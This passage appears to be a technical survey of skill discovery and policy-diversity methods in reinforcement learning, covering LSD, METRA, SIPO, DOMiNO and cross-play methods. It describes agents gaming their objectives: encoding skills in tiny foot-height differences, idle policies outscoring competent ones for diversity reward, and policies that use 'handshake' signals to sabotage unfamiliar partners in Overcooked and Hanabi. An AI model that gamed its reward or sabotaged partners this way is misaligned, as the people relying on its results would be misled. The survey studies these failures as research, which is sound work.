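*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes how a walking robot could exploit this ceiling. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and plans by choosing skills that each last ten steps. A mutual-information reward discourages the policy from ignoring the chosen skill. If the dynamics are deterministic, a good model can predict the height of one foot at a given moment very precisely. The policy can then encode the skill in that height, lifting the foot 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another, without otherwise changing the walk.

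The example of the two heights is hypothetical, but the researchers also show a real policy that collapsed. Its skills all seemed to produce the same clockwise turn, even though training included the mutual-information reward.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the discriminator's input. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm. From one reading of the foot's height, the best possible discriminator can tell 9 cm from 10 cm only 54 per cent of the time, but it can tell 9 cm from 60 cm almost always. The policy therefore has to make a larger difference to earn the same reward.

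Averaging can still reveal small differences despite the noise. If the noise is independent at every step and the foot stays a centimetre higher throughout, averaging ten readings raises the accuracy to 62 per cent and averaging a hundred raises it to 84. A more serious limit is that noise forces the policy to make differences larger but not more relevant, so the policy can still succeed by waving one foot about.

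Too much noise also hides the differences that matter. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), which uses skill discovery to teach robots movements such as crawling, reports that heavy observation noise made training unstable. The researchers therefore started with little noise and added more once the skills worked.

The reward can be useful despite its ceiling. When Xie and colleagues removed the reward from a task in which a four-legged robot gets up and walks, the robot learned more slowly.

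### Why many skills stand still

Skills trained in this way often barely move. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace this to a property of mutual information. For any reversible transformation f of the states,

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z).

Stretching all distances a hundredfold therefore leaves the score unchanged. Infinitely many sets of skills reach the maximum score, and training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to learn. The researchers trained DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need), a well-known method of this kind, on Ant. Stationary postures were the easiest skills to learn, so it learned a variety of those instead of ways to walk. The discriminator could recover the label from the joint angles alone.

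The reward also discourages exploration, which Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) identified as a second cause in *Explore, Discover and Learn*. In their analysis of an idealised search with N skills and perfect probability estimates, a familiar state can earn up to ln N, while a state that no skill has visited earns 0 because nothing yet links it to any label. A skill therefore gives up reward when it leaves familiar states. In a maze, the existing methods divided up the area that a policy with random weights already reached, and most of their skills went to different parts of the first room.

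Campos and colleagues first gather states from across the environment, then assign labels to regions of them, and only then train a policy to reach each region. Gathering the states requires a way to reach them or someone who can supply them. Li and colleagues instead train several discriminators and add a reward bonus in states where the discriminators disagree, which are usually states they have little data on. In Park and colleagues' 2022 experiments, however, adding an exploration signal to skill discovery did not produce large, consistent movements.

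Adding a task reward does not necessarily solve the problem. Fu and colleagues ran SMERL on simulated football and gave its discriminator the same inputs as one of their own measures. SMERL's four policies contained an average of 1.3 distinct strategies with three attackers, 1.3 in the counter-attack and 1.0 at the corner. Training from different random seeds produced more in all three situations. The discriminator's score may not be the only cause, since SMERL trains one network for all its skills and that sharing could also make them alike.

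### Choosing the discriminator's inputs

The simplest remedy is to withhold the irrelevant features from the discriminator. If Ant's discriminator receives only the robot's horizontal position, a new posture earns no reward and the robot has to travel. This works, but Park and colleagues (2022) point out that someone must choose the features, and that the choice limits what the search can find. For example, a discriminator that receives only position will never reward a new way of standing up.

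Li and colleagues say that the discriminator's inputs should depend on which differences the user wants. Information about the body is enough to separate body movements, but separating gaits also requires information about the joints. They trained a four-legged robot to imitate an unlabelled mixture of six motions, including a trot, a leap and a wave. With six labels, each label came to represent a different motion. With more than six, the extra labels produced blends of the original motions that still followed speed commands well. These extra skills were less distinct, but they remained useful because imitation had confined them to plausible movement.

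Some methods also constrain the features a skill is not meant to control. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills to control chosen variables while changing little else. It also describes an earlier method, DUSDi, which maximises mutual information between a skill and its target variables and minimises it for the others. Under DUSDi, a skill meant to move a cup loses reward if it also switches on a lamp in a way that reveals which skill is running.

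Selecting features does not remove the ceiling. A discriminator that receives only horizontal position can still separate a skill that stops after 1.00 metres from one that stops after 1.01. Feature selection determines which features the skills must differ in, but a method needs something else to set how large the differences must be.

### Rewarding distance travelled

Park and colleagues' 2022 method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), makes the size of the difference count. It uses labels that are directions instead of numbers from one to ten. A network φ maps each state to a point in the same space as the labels, and Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is the change from the first state of an episode to the last. With a Gaussian discriminator, the mutual-information objective becomes, apart from constants,

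−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The first term rewards a change in the direction of the label, while the second penalises a large change. The third does not depend on the policy. LSD keeps only the first term:

maximise E[Δ·z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Without the constraint, φ could increase its outputs without limit while the robot stood still. With it, Δ can't be longer than the distance between the first and last states, so a longer Δ eventually requires a larger change in the world. If the state is the height of the crane's arm in metres and z has length 1, a one-centimetre movement earns at most 0.01 and a one-metre movement can earn 1. The discriminator's score could give both movements the maximum reward.

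LSD covered more of the state space than earlier methods in five simulated robot environments, without hand-picked features. But it measures ordinary distance, which gives every variable equal weight. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran LSD on a robot arm that could push an object. The skills moved the gripper in many directions but left the object alone, because moving the gripper was an easier way to cover distance.

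### Rewarding changes that are hard to control

The 2023 paper replaces ordinary distance with a measure of how unusual a change is for the current skills:

d(s, s′) = −ln p(s′|s).

A second network learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s, giving a predicted average μ and a spread Σ. Apart from constants and scaling, the distance in practice is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − μ).

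If an object hardly ever moves, its expected spread is small, so even a short push counts as a large distance. As pushing becomes routine, the spread grows and the reward for pushing shrinks, which directs the search towards something harder. Dividing by the spread also makes the distance the same whether a variable is in metres or millimetres. With this distance, the robot arm learned to push the object in different directions without a task reward or an instruction to attend to the object.

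An unusual change may still be irrelevant. Suppose the robot's lamp has a stiff switch that works once in 20 attempts. Turning the lamp on then has a distance of ln 20, about 3.0, while a step that the robot takes half the time has a distance of ln 2, about 0.69. The search would practise the switch until it became easy. Uncontrollable noise is less of a problem, because the policy can't make random flicker match a label. But the objective rewards distractions that are controllable and difficult.

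### Measuring distance in time

METRA, short for Metric-Aware Abstraction, measures distance by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) presents LSD, the controllability method and METRA as one scheme with different distances. In METRA, consecutive states can be at most 1 apart in the space of labels, however much the raw numbers change.

This handles the original lamp. The robot can switch it in one step, so the lamp can contribute a distance of at most 1, while either door is ten steps from the start and can contribute up to 10. METRA also does not need a list of physical variables, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that it scales to learning locomotion from images. However, it would fail with a dimmer that moves one notch per step, because ten steps can take the dimmer as far from its starting setting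 as the door is from the robot's starting position.

Counting steps also favours some movements over others. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* warns that the objective produces skills that move through the state space as fast as possible, which may be undesirable. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) finds that the objective strongly favours skills with the shortest possible period. The paper adds a second label that sets the period, so a user can vary a movement's rhythm separately from its direction.

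METRA and LSD also have difficulty with skills that end where they began. Both give a reward of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z at each step, which adds up to Δ·z over an episode. A punch that returns to exactly the starting pose has Δ = 0, so its rewards cancel, even though it is a useful skill in boxing.

A complicated body can also travel through the state space in many ways without doing anything recognisable. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions, and the humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and apparently at random. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, and only a small share of them resemble what a person would call a skill.

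### Guidance from recorded motions and games

Rho and colleagues' 2025 method therefore starts from examples. They chose 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching. Before the robot practises anything, an encoder learns to map all the states in one recording to one direction and to give different recordings different directions. The policy then earns

r = C + κ μ(s)·z,

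where μ(s) is the direction assigned to the current state, z is the target direction, and C and κ are constants. When z belongs to a recording, this mutual-information reward becomes a reward for imitation. When z lies between recordings, the policy searches for a new movement, and a penalty keeps the encoder close to what it learned from the examples.

The humanoid learned to imitate the recorded motions and found variations on them. An idle twitch should earn little reward unless it makes the state resemble the target motion, because the meaning of each direction no longer depends on what the policy happens to do first. However, the recordings largely determine what the search can find, and a varied collection can be expensive to prepare.

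In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the rules of a game instead of the recordings. Two simulated robots wrestle, fence, box or play air hockey. A high-level policy picks one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a low-level policy carries it out. The high-level policy trains on the game reward alone, while the low-level policy also receives a small mutual-information bonus. The researchers argue that mutual information mainly labels behaviours that something else has produced, in this case the need to beat an opponent.

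To check the results, they had one AI model describe a video of each skill and measured how different the descriptions were. Their skills scored about twice as high as the best of three earlier methods on Ant and a humanoid, and 28 per cent higher on a robot arm. Five participants, two of them authors, also chose skills to steer robots through mazes and push a cube, and succeeded in at least 84 per cent of attempts on each task.

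A static skill can be useful. Each air-hockey skill moved the arm to a region of the table and kept it there, which looks much like the posing that troubled earlier researchers, but switching between the skills produced fast movements that struck the puck.

The game still requires human choices. The researchers wrote rewards for approaching the opponent and pushing it towards the edge, and they withheld the opponent's state from the discriminator. In wrestling and boxing they also withheld the robot's previous action, which could have revealed the label. A robot also cannot learn skills that the game does not require. For example, the researchers do not expect a robot to learn to handle small objects from boxing.

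### Distance between separate policies

Fu and colleagues apply distance to a set of separate policies that must all perform the task. Their general measure is

D(π₁, π₂) = E[g(d(s, s′))].

Each pair consists of a state s from one policy and a state s′ from the other, d is the distance between them, and g converts that distance into a score. This kind of measure ranked the paths correctly in their grid world, whereas measures of state occupancy, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, give the maximum value to any two paths with no squares in common, even if the paths run side by side.

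They turn the idea into a reward in two ways. Both compare a state s of the new policy with states s′ that an earlier policy visited, in an episode of H steps. The first uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity:

r = −(1/H) E[exp(−‖s − s′‖²/(2σ²))].

If s matches the earlier states, the reward is −1/H, and it rises towards 0 as s moves away from them. The width σ sets how large a difference must be to remove most of the penalty. In football and StarCraft the researchers used σ² = 0.02, so σ is about 0.14. At a distance of σ, 61 per cent of the penalty remains, and at 3σ only about 1 per cent does. The kernel therefore also gives almost no extra reward beyond a certain distance, but the designer can set that distance by choosing σ.

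The second form uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one set of states would have to move to match the other:

r = (1/H) [f(s) − E f(s′)].

Here f is a network trained to score the new policy's states as far above those of the old policies as possible, but its scores for any two states can differ by no more than the distance between them. LSD places the same restriction on φ. The reward can keep growing as the policies move apart.

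The researchers tested whether this form could ignore irrelevant inputs. In the football scenario with three attackers, they added random noise to the usual description of the players and ball. The resulting input, listed as 36-dimensional, had as many noise values as real ones. The search still found three distinct strategies among four policies, the same number as with the usual input and with a full description of 115 numbers.

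That is weaker evidence than it appears, because training from different random seeds had already found 2.7 strategies in the same situation, which left little room for any method to stand out. The noise was also an easy kind of irrelevant feature, since it does not change the true Wasserstein distance if it has the same distribution under every policy and is independent of the play. A policy can, however, increase the distance by turning on a lamp it controls, because this moves its states away from the old ones.

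The test used only the Wasserstein form, and the kernel would probably do worse. With σ² = 0.02, a single noise value with a variance of 1 multiplies the average kernel value by about 0.1, since two states that otherwise match will rarely have similar noise. Several such noise values would make almost every pair of states look completely different.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures can fail when the state contains many irrelevant features, because the policies may differ only in those. They also assume that the state consists of meaningful quantities, such as the positions of players. When only images are available, a network has to learn a representation, and the results depend on its quality. In one test, they gave the Wasserstein measure camera images of a walking humanoid instead of physical variables. The diversity of the joint forces, which the measure did not use,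 averaged 0.62 with images and 0.71 with physical variables. Both were higher than the best earlier method's 0.53, but the image result came from only three runs and varied widely.

### Choosing by hand

Choosing features or a distance always involves judging what matters in the task. If we describe the robot by its two coordinates and a third number, which is 0 when the lamp is off and w when it is on, then two robots on the same square with different lamp settings are w apart, while two robots in different doorways with the same setting are 6 apart. The lamp matters more than the door at w = 10, matters less at w = 1, and has no effect on the distance at w = 0. A programmer who codes the lamp as 0 or 1 sets w to 1, even without meaning to choose a weight.

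Automatic methods still depend on a judgement about which differences matter, but it is built into what they reward. The controllability method favours what is difficult, METRA favours what takes many steps, and the 2025 humanoid method favours whatever resembles its 20 recordings. Even the check on the game-trained skills depended on a choice of which features to describe. For the robot arm, the researchers asked the AI model which region of the table the arm moved over, so two ways of moving over the same region would have received similar descriptions.

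The argument for choosing variables by hand is that it takes little effort and anyone can read the list and object to an item, which is much harder with a learned distance. A designer also often knows things that can't be learned from the states, such as that a patient cares about the number of doses or that a goalkeeper cares where a shot comes from. Fu and colleagues relied on this kind of knowledge themselves in StarCraft and football, where they gave their measure information about their own side and left out the enemies. The 2025 locomotion study likewise used body height as an input to get the robot to crawl.

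The argument against listing the relevant features by hand is that designers can include only the differences they have already thought of. A designer who supplies body height will get crawling, but may miss a better way under the obstacle, such as rolling sideways. The designer must also make a new list for every task, and even a plausible list can include a distraction, such as the cube's final orientation in Braun and colleagues' pushing task. With camera images, there may be no list of features to choose from.

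How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. A clinician who wants a choice between dosing schedules can name the relevant features in advance and lose little. Someone looking for unanticipated behaviour would lose much more that way, and may do better to remove only the features known to be irrelevant. This usually takes several rounds, because it may become obvious that a feature is irrelevant only after the policies have used it. For example, once the designer removes the lamp, the next set of robots may all take the same path while facing in different directions.

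## Policies that are different because they fail

A diversity measure can reward bad policies even if it ignores every irrelevant feature of the state. Policies that succeed at the same task must have something in common, such as reaching a doorway by the tenth step. A policy that ignores the task doesn't have this constraint, so it can often differ more from the others than any competent policy can.

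### When the bonus outbids the task

Suppose a search scores each new policy by its return plus λ times its distance from an earlier policy. One candidate is competent, with a return of 9 and a distance of 2. Another is idle, with a return of 0 and a distance of 12. Their scores are

competent: 9 + 2λ

idle: 12λ.

The idle policy wins when 10λ exceeds 9, or when λ is above 0.9. This critical weight is the return the idle policy loses divided by the distance it gains, so it depends on the units. Converting the distances from metres to centimetres would lower it from 0.9 to 0.009.

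A weight that is safe at the end of training may be too large at the start. While the best policy found so far earns only 1 at a distance of 2, the idle policy scores higher at any λ above 0.1, and training may never reach the return of 9. The critical weight also falls if the bonus sums the distances from several earlier policies. With three earlier policies, all at the same distances, the critical weight is 0.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of bonus often needs weights that shrink during training, which is hard to arrange with many earlier policies, and that each extra policy makes the estimated bonus noisier.

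A fixed weight can't produce a compromise between the two candidates either. Suppose a policy acts competently in a share p of its episodes and idles in the rest. Its average return is 9p and its average distance is 12 − 10p, so its score is

9p + λ(12 − 10p) = 12λ + (9 − 10λ)p.

This score is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 1 or p = 0, unless λ is exactly 0.9, in which case every p scores the same. That may be why the walkers in the 2022 DOMiNO experiments switched abruptly between pursuing only diversity and pursuing only quality.

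In their 2021 experiments, Zahavy and colleagues often found that the diversity reward could be little more than the negative of the task reward. They warn that training with a fixed weight might then swing between the two rewards and produce nothing useful.

### One outlier for the whole population

When a search trains a set of policies together, one failing policy may be enough to raise the diversity score. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) warn of this in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*. In batch reinforcement learning, a program learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error on the real system. If the diversity bonus is the average distance between pairs of policies, all the policies but one can concentrate on the task while the last one supplies the diversity. They argue this from the formula and do not measure how often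 it happens.

Suppose ten competent policies each have a return of 9 and are 2 apart. Replacing one with an idle policy at a distance of 12 from the rest lowers the average return to 8.1. The idle policy belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs, so the average distance doubles from 2 to 4. The replacement raises the objective when λ is above 0.45, which is half the critical weight for a single policy. A second idle policy, also 12 from everything else, adds only 1.8 to the average distance and doesn't improve the objective until λ reaches about 0.51. Between those two weights, the best population has exactly one idle policy.

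Najib and colleagues instead reward the smallest distance between any two policies. A single outlier doesn't increase this reward, because the other nine policies are still 2 apart. But if nine of the ten policies fail in different ways, so that all ten are 12 apart, the smallest distance rises to 12 and the average return falls to 0.9. That population scores highest when λ is above 0.81, so rewarding the smallest distance prevents a single outlier but can still favor a population in which most policies fail.

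They also exempt one policy from the diversity term, so that at least one always concentrates on reward and safety. All ten collect data for the next round of training, but only the exempt policy counts in the evaluation. On a simulator of industrial control problems, the cost fell from 216.5 in the initial data to 182.7 after four rounds, compared with 188.9 without the diversity term. The second figure has a standard error of 4.8, so the gap could be chance. The comparison also doesn't measure how well the other nine policies did the task.

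### Losing reward on the way to the goal

A diversity bonus can also keep a policy from ever finding the task reward. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* analyses robots that receive a reward of 1 for completing a task and nothing before that, plus β times the discriminator reward, ln q(z|s) − ln p(z). The discriminator reward falls to 0 in states that no skill has visited, a drawback that Campos and colleagues identified. With three equally likely labels, a robot that enters such states can lose ln 3, or about 1.10, of discriminator reward at every step, while the task reward is still many steps away.

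More data removes that loss if the new states turn out to belong to one skill. It doesn't help in states that every successful skill must cross, because the label can never be identified from those states. Suppose all routes to a door share a corridor of six squares. The robot loses 6 × 1.10, or 6.6, in bonus by crossing it, which outweighs the reward of 1 once β is above about 0.15.

The reward can even be negative. If one skill already uses the corridor and the discriminator gives any other label there a probability of 0.01, a second skill that enters receives ln 0.01 − ln(1/3), or about −3.5, at each step. This penalty can keep the other skills out once the first has succeeded.

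The 2025 paper's remedy is to look for variety only among successes. The researchers sort the states in human demonstrations into three patterns, train a policy to imitate each pattern, and then train all three further using only the task reward. In simulated manipulation, the average distance between trajectories was 26.4, compared with 10.5 for the same kind of training without patterns. In one task, the robot learned to turn a book clockwise or anticlockwise to fit it into a holder.

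This method needs demonstrations that already contain several strategies, and its last stage does not search for new ones. The researchers also left skill-discovery methods out of their comparison because those methods typically succeed less often, so the experiments do not test the argument about lost bonuses.

### Learning from other policies' data

Policies in a varied population can perform badly even without a diversity bonus. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro et al., 2024) compared a single agent with ensembles of ten agents that take turns acting, one per episode, and all learn from a shared store of experience. Each ensemble member has its own network and produces only a tenth of the data it learns from. The single agent had the same amount of data and the same network size. The ensemble members did worse in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four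 simulated robot tasks.

In an experiment to find the cause, pairs of agents learned from exactly the same batches of data, but one agent acted in 90 per cent of the episodes and the other in 10 per cent. The agent that rarely acted did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between the single agent and the ensemble members. Since both had learned from the same data, the likely explanation is that an agent learns poorly from behaviour unlike its own. The variety of the data probably helped, because ensemble members did better than the agent that rarely acted.

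Earlier researchers missed the problem because they usually reported the result of a vote among all the agents, which often makes up for the loss in individual performance. In most of the games where the vote beat the single agent, the individual agents in the group were worse than that agent. Voting doesn't help someone who wants ten separate policies to choose from.

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies. A larger store of experience helped in two of the robot tasks but made little difference in most of the Atari games. Smaller ensembles and partly shared networks improved the individual agents, but the agents then disagreed less, so voting helped less. Having each agent also learn to predict the others' estimates of future reward worked better, reducing the performance loss in both the robot tasks and the Atari games.

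Weak policies in a diverse population may result from the policies learning from one another's experience rather than from too large a diversity bonus.

### What difference cost a simulated humanoid

In 2023, Fu and colleagues reported return and diversity for seven ways of training a simulated humanoid. Their method, SIPO, trains policies one after another. It has two versions, SIPO-RBF, which uses the kernel, and SIPO-WD, which uses the Wasserstein distance. The other methods include DIPG, by Masood and Doshi-Velez, and DvD, which trains a population together and rewards differences in action. Each diversity method produced four policies, and the diversity score is the average distance between the policies' joint torques, the turning forces at the joints.

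| Method | Average return | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 5299 | not given |
| DIPG | 5191 | 0.12 |
| DvD | 4498 | 0.40 |
| SMERL | 4253 | 0.01 |
| SIPO-WD | 3763 | 0.71 |
| SIPO-RBF | 3508 | 0.53 |
| RSPO | 1455 | 0.53 |

RSPO and SIPO-RBF have the same diversity score, but RSPO's policies achieve less than half the return. Joint torques differ between two ways of walking and also between walking and falling over, so the score alone can't distinguish a new gait from a failure. SMERL reduced the return by a fifth and added almost no diversity. Among DIPG, DvD and SIPO-WD, the methods with higher diversity had lower returns.

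Fu and colleagues compared their own method with competing methods, which they re-implemented in their own code. For RSPO, they followed the published code, and two of them had helped develop the method, so a careless re-implementation is less likely. They also excluded torques from the inputs to the diversity measures, but RSPO rewards different actions and so encourages different joint torques anyway.

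Performance also dropped in football's corner scenario, where RSPO's policies won 23 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for plain training. In some rounds, RSPO's policy produced no winning trajectories. On the two StarCraft maps, however, every method's policies won at least 85 per cent of their matches on average, so how much performance is lost by seeking diversity depends heavily on the task.

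The averages hide a steady decline in return across SIPO-RBF's four successive humanoid policies, which earned 4864, 3747, 3092 and 2333. The last earned less than half as much as the first. Each policy after the first must differ from all the earlier ones. Later policies may have earned less because good ways of walking ran out, or because the extra constraints made training harder. The returns alone aren't enough to tell which.

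SIPO-WD's policies earned 3909, 3784, 3770 and 3590, a fall of only 8 per cent from first to last. Their average is 1536 below plain training, but the first policy, which had no earlier policy to avoid, was already 1390 below. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, such as a difference in training set-up or chance, so the table overstates how much diversity lowered SIPO-WD's scores.

Policies trained later in a sequence do not always perform worse. When SIPO-WD trained seven policies one after another in football with three attackers, the sixth had the highest win rate. In order, the policies won 92, 82, 91, 64, 85, 93 and 65 per cent of the time.

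### Training on the task only when a trajectory is new

One remedy is to stop paying for distance once a policy is different enough. RSPO does this by filtering trajectories. It maximises

J_filter = E[φ(τ) Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where φ(τ) is 1 if trajectory τ is sufficiently unlikely under every earlier policy and 0 otherwise. The test for earlier policy j is

−Σ ln πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ) ≥ δ.

With a threshold of 2, the competent policy from the earlier example passes and earns 9. The idle policy also passes but earns 0, because its extra distance has no value. If the threshold is 3, the competent policy fails and earns 0.

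The filter can discard most of the data early in training, when few trajectories pass, so Zhou and colleagues give RSPO's diversity bonus to the trajectories that fail the filter. This can keep a policy below the threshold if it hasn't yet found any task reward, because it gets a bonus just below the threshold and nothing just above it.

A suitable threshold also differs from one earlier policy to the next, so the researchers set it to a fixed multiple of the distance between each earlier policy and a completely random one. They still have to choose the multiple for each task.

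RSPO found distinct winning strategies on the StarCraft maps, but filtering worked badly elsewhere. When Fu and colleagues put filtering into SIPO-WD for football, the number of distinct strategies among four policies fell from 3.0 to 1.3 with three attackers and to 1.0 in the other two scenarios. They kept all the other settings they had chosen for the original version, which may have put filtering at a disadvantage.

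### Weights that adjust during training

SIPO uses an adaptive multiplier instead, a weight that changes while the policy learns. For each earlier policy j, it adds

λⱼ (D(π, πⱼ) − δ)

to the return. The policy tries to raise the total while a separate update to λⱼ tries to lower it. If the policy is too close, the bracket is negative and λⱼ grows, which increases the pressure to move away. Once the distance exceeds δ, λⱼ shrinks towards 0 and the task reward dominates again. An idle policy can't keep profiting from a distance of 12 when the threshold is 2.

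In the football experiments, replacing the adaptive multipliers with a fixed weight of 0.2 produced only one distinct strategy among four policies in the scenario with three attackers. In the other two scenarios, training did not converge.

Researchers who use adaptive multipliers still have to choose settings. Fu and colleagues train two policies without constraints, measure the distance between them, and set δ to 1.2 or 1.4 times that distance. They also have to scale the diversity reward so its largest value is of the same order of magnitude as the largest return. If the scale is too large, the policy oscillates around the threshold, and if it is too small, the policies end up alike.

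### What a return floor keeps out

A return floor puts the adaptive weight on the other side. In the 2021 method of Zahavy and colleagues, the reward at each step is

r = w · r_task + (1 − w) · r_diversity,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that rises below the floor and falls above it. It can hover around the point where the competent and idle policies tie, and so hold the return near the floor, which no fixed weight can do.

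With a floor of 0.9, simulated walkers learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with their legs spread, or while stamping. All but one of the policies in the two walker tasks met the floor. If no different policy is good enough, the method returns good policies that resemble each other instead of different ones that fail.

Fu and colleagues got that result when they re-implemented DOMiNO, the later version of this method, for the humanoid. Its diversity was only 0.01 despite their efforts to improve it, and they left it out of their main comparison.

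The SIPO paper also shares Zhou and colleagues' objection that a floor on payoff can exclude real strategies with lower payoffs. For example, in the football corner scenario, SIPO found four strategies that won 78, 57, 56 and 31 per cent of the time. A floor at 0.9 of the best win rate would have kept only the first.

The estimate of the best return also affects how many policies a floor excludes. A floor at 90 per cent of plain training's 5299 would reject all four SIPO-WD humanoid policies in the table above. DOMiNO takes the best return from its own first policy, so a weak first policy lowers the floor for the rest. With that estimate, the floor here would be 3518 and all four policies would pass.

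The objection is strongest when the searcher wants to find every way a game can settle, and weaker when someone needs a backup that works. But without a floor on return, it can be hard to tell a weaker strategy from a failure. Fu's and Zhou's groups both look for locally optimal policies, which no small change would improve. This rules out a good strategy that is only half learned, but not a policy that leaves a robot in the corner of the room, because if the only reward is for reaching a door, a small change to the robot's path still earns nothing.

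### What a return floor lets through

A floor of 0.9 lets a policy give up a tenth of the return for diversity, which it can do by failing in some episodes. In the earlier example, where the floor is 8.1, a policy that acts competently in nine episodes out of ten and idles in the tenth has an average return of exactly 8.1, and its average distance rises from 2 to 3. A floor on every episode would prevent this, but in a task with random results it would also reject good policies that had bad luck. A floor also cannot detect a policy that does well with copies of itself and fails only with unfamiliar partners.

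More often, the policies that pass are competent but nearly the same. Braun and colleagues tested this in 2025 on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm had to steer a rod between six cylinders to a goal line, with a penalty for touching a cylinder. The researchers asked for ten policies that each earned at least 75 per cent of the best return. In the other, a robot had to push a cube as far as possible from the centre of a table, and they asked for four policies that each earned at least 60 per cent of the best return.

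Both floors were lower than the usual 0.9, but DOMiNO found only a few of the routes past the cylinders. Some of its policies for the cube overlapped, and many differed only subtly, for example in the cube's final orientation. The diversity measure used all 19 numbers that described the robot and the cube, so these differences could raise the diversity score without reducing the return. Adding random noise to the actions helped only partly.

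The researchers attribute this to poor exploration. All the policies start from random network weights, and the diversity reward then pushes them apart only within the small area they already reach. To fix this, the researchers first search over whole paths instead of network weights. For the rod, a path is a smooth curve set by ten control points with two coordinates each, so the search varies only 20 numbers. A separate population of paths evolves for each future policy, with an adaptive weight that balances novelty against task reward.

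The second stage trains the policies with DOMiNO on equal parts new experience and the better paths from the first stage. These policies covered almost all routes past the cylinders and pushed the cube in four different directions. The floors were the same as before, so they can't have limited the earlier policies.

Varied starting data did not preserve diversity on its own. When Braun and colleagues trained on the same paths for the cube but rewarded only the return, the policies were less diverse. With the diversity reward, the return was slightly lower, which they attribute to the slack in the floor. The method also needed more experience than plain DOMiNO to learn the cylinder task, and its returns varied widely across five runs.

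## Policies that sabotage unfamiliar partners

Some researchers who study cooperative games measure how different policies are by how badly they play with unfamiliar partners. They take one player from each of two separately trained teams, put them together and see how far the score falls. If the score stays the same, the differences between the teams don't matter to the task.

In self-play, a policy is teamed with copies of itself, and in cross-play it is teamed with separately trained policies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions into pots and deliver the soup. Two teams divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. TrajeDi would count the teams as different, but a cook from one can work with a cook from the other without losing any reward,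 so they count as the same when compared by cross-play reward.

A simple way to search for incompatible policies is LIPO, a 2023 method by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul. As Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, write it, each policy π has the objective

maximise J(π, π) − λ · max J(π, π′),

where J is the return of a pair and the maximum runs over the other policies π′ in the population. The formula subtracts the score with the most compatible of them.

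Sarkar and colleagues justify this by asking how much a new policy adds to a set that must cope with future partners. The set's expected score rises by at least

p(π) · [J(π, π) − max J(π, π′)],

where p(π) is the chance that a future partner plays like π. If an existing policy already works well with such a partner, the bracket is close to zero.

The idea was tested on a game in which two players each make a few left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many ways of playing earn one reward and are compatible with each other, while a single way earns another reward and is incompatible with the rest. A method that rewarded different actions typically returned several versions of the common solution. Penalising cross-play instead consistently led the second policy to the rare one.

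### How a handshake defeats the measure

Suppose two robots have to cooperate to get through either of two doors, and an existing policy always uses the left one. With λ = 0.5, three new policies might score as follows.

| New policy | Self-play | Cross-play with the old policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the left door | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Uses the right door | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Uses the left door but blocks strangers | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |

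The third policy flashes its lamp at the first step, which incurs a penalty of 0.1. If its partner flashes too, they go through the left door together. Otherwise it stands in the doorway. It gets the highest score without ever finding the right door. The lamp makes this possible, even though cross-play was supposed to make the lamp irrelevant.

Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In their example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy would pick it up, so if the plate is still there a moment later, the cook stops cooperating. Such deliberately bad play is sabotage, and it can begin as early as the second step. It barely lowers the self-play score, because copies always pass the handshake and never reach the situations where the sabotage happens.

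Few people would ruin a game because their partner ignored a plate, so p(π) is close to zero for a policy that does this. Such a policy adds almost nothing to the set, but LIPO's objective leaves out p(π).

### Sabotage in Hanabi

In 2023, Cui and colleagues measured sabotage in two-player Hanabi. The players must stack cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, and on each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. They lose a life when either of them plays a card that doesn't fit. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of 0 out of 25, so the quickest way to ruin a game is to play three cards that can't fit.

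The researchers chose four fixed partners. One favoured hints about rank, one favoured hints about colour, one imitated human players, and one was trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages private codes. Against each partner, they trained three new policies from different random seeds. Their baseline, a simpler version of LIPO, played three-quarters of its games with a copy of itself and the rest with the fixed partner, where the sign of the reward was reversed.

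The baseline policies averaged between 23.8 and 23.9 points in self-play and at most 0.01 with the fixed partner. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a policy played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The baseline policies did this 1.1 to 2.4 times a game. The lowest figure, for the partner that favours colour hints, probably understates the problem. A colour alone rarely proves that a card is unplayable, and the policy trained against this partner played cards it had no hints about, which the count excludes.

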